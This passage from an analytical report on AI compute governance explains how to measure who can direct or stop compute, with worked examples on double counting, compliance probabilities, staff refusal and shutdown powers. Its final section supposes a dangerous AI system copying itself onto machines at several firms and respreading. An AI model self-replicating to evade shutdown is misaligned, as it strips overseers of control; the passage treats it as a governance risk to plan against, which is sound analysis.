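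### Combining chips, operators, models and laws

A single index of control might add up a party's points for chips, data centers, models and legal powers, but this would count some control several times. Google, for example, owns chips, runs the data centers that hold them, and develops models that run on them, so it would get points three times for its ability to direct the same machines.

The same compute can also be counted more than once when the layers belong to different companies. Epoch AI describes the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle reportedly buys all the compute, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the machines. The site had about 250,000 H100e in September 2025. A table that credited the full amount to the chip owner, again to the site owners and again to the user would show a total of 750,000.

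The solution is to list each block of compute once and record whether each party can direct it, stop it, or neither. A legal power changes which parties can direct or stop a block, but doesn't add compute to the table. If experts think a firm would comply with a government order, the table lists the government as able to direct that firm's chips, perhaps with a probability based on the compulsion scores.

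For example, suppose all five firms depend on one foreign company's model, which runs only with that company's permission. The executive would still direct A, C and E.

| Party | Compute it can direct | Compute it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | 60%, if the model's developer agrees | 60% |
| B | 25%, if the developer agrees | 25% |
| D | 15%, if the developer agrees | 15% |
| Foreign model developer | 0% | 100% |

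The last column adds up to 200% because several parties can stop the same machines, so its shares should never be summed or put into an HHI.

Averaging would hide the developer's veto. An index might give the executive 60 points for chips, 60 for operation, 100 for legal power at home and 0 for models. The average, 55, would suggest a moderately powerful executive. The lowest score, 0, is the right overall score because the executive can't run the model at all if the developer refuses.

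When one input can substitute for another, the score should come from the best available option. For example, if the executive can download an open-weight model that is good enough for the task, the foreign developer's veto no longer matters. The overall score should therefore take the highest score among substitutes at each step in the chain, and then the lowest of those scores along the chain.

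Even taking the lowest score can mislead when it is applied to national totals. If an executive owns 60% of a country's chips and its agencies operate 60%, the lowest score is 60, but as few as 20% of the country's chips may be both owned by the executive and operated by its agencies. Researchers have to apply the rule to each block of compute before adding up the results.

### Unknown authority and staff who refuse

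Companies seldom publish who holds their administrator passwords or who can overrule whom, so a researcher may have to guess the most important inputs. Small uncertainties can then change the results a lot. Suppose nobody knows whether C would obey the executive. If it would, the HHI is 4,450 and the executive has all the voting power. If it wouldn't, the HHI is 2,850 and the executive has half the voting power. As with disputed laws, it is better to publish both results and name the firm they depend on than to publish a midpoint.

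Probabilities of compliance help only if the researcher considers how the decisions are related. Suppose the probabilities that A, C and E would comply with an order are 80%, 50% and 90%, and the executive needs all three for a majority. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three comply is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%. If one court ruling would sway all three, that chance could be as high as 50%.

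Staff refusal is harder still to predict, but a simple calculation shows when it is likely to matter. Suppose the president can replace the chief executives of A, C and E, and each administrator there has an independent 30% chance of cooperating. A needs at least two of six, and the chance of getting them is

1 − 0.7⁶ − 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 58%.

The chance is 66% at C and 51% at E. Multiplying the three chances gives the president a 19% chance of getting a majority of the compute. But the president has a 93% chance of getting at least one of the three firms, and so at least 10% of the compute. A workforce in which most people would refuse can therefore protect well against someone taking over most of a country's compute but poorly against someone taking the small amount needed for surveillance.

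The assumption that administrators decide independently is doubtful, because a public refusal may encourage others to refuse and arresting the first person who refuses may deter them. The president could also replace administrators over several months. Companies could run exercises to find out how few people can redirect their machines, but an exercise can't show what those people would do under threat.

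### How quickly the figures age

Ownership data can be out of date within months, both because the stock of chips grows so fast and because owners can rent their chips to competitors. Epoch AI reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone had more than half as much compute as xAI had owned at the end of 2025. Ownership data still counts the rented compute as xAI's, although Anthropic now decides what runs on it.

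Anthropic is also becoming a chip owner. Epoch AI reports that it ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUv7 chips from the chip designer Broadcom, with about one gigawatt due in 2026. That is roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. If they all arrive, Anthropic could become one of the largest owners, though it barely appears as one in Epoch AI's 2025 figures.

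Such purchases could spread ownership while use becomes more concentrated. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter ending in January 2026 also suggest wider ownership, since customers outside the five hyperscalers led its growth. However, OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, and their share was rising. Epoch AI gives what it calls a naive illustration: if they had 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. This is still a good reason to calculate concentration separately for owners and users, and to date each result.

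### When dispersed control is dangerous

A low concentration score isn't always good. If many parties have enough compute to do serious harm, any of them might do it through malice, carelessness or weak security. Suppose each holder has enough compute for the dangerous task and an independent 1% chance a year of causing a disaster. With five holders, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 5%, and with 50 it is about 39%. Dividing a large cluster among 50 owners reduces the risk if the task needs the whole cluster, but may increase it if a few servers are enough.

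Dispersed control can also make it harder to respond to an accident. In the five-firm country, at least five people have to refuse in order to block every attempt to redirect 10% of the compute. If a dangerous AI system had copied itself onto machines at all five firms, each firm would have to act to remove it. A delay at one firm could let the system spread again.

A single safety authority could act faster, which is part of the case for giving one official a shutdown power, as the AI Kill Switch Act would. A country could require many people to agree before anyone redirects a large cluster, but let a few people shut it down. If a shutdown had to apply to all of a system's users at once, the official would find it harder to use against political opponents, because the official's allies would lose access too.
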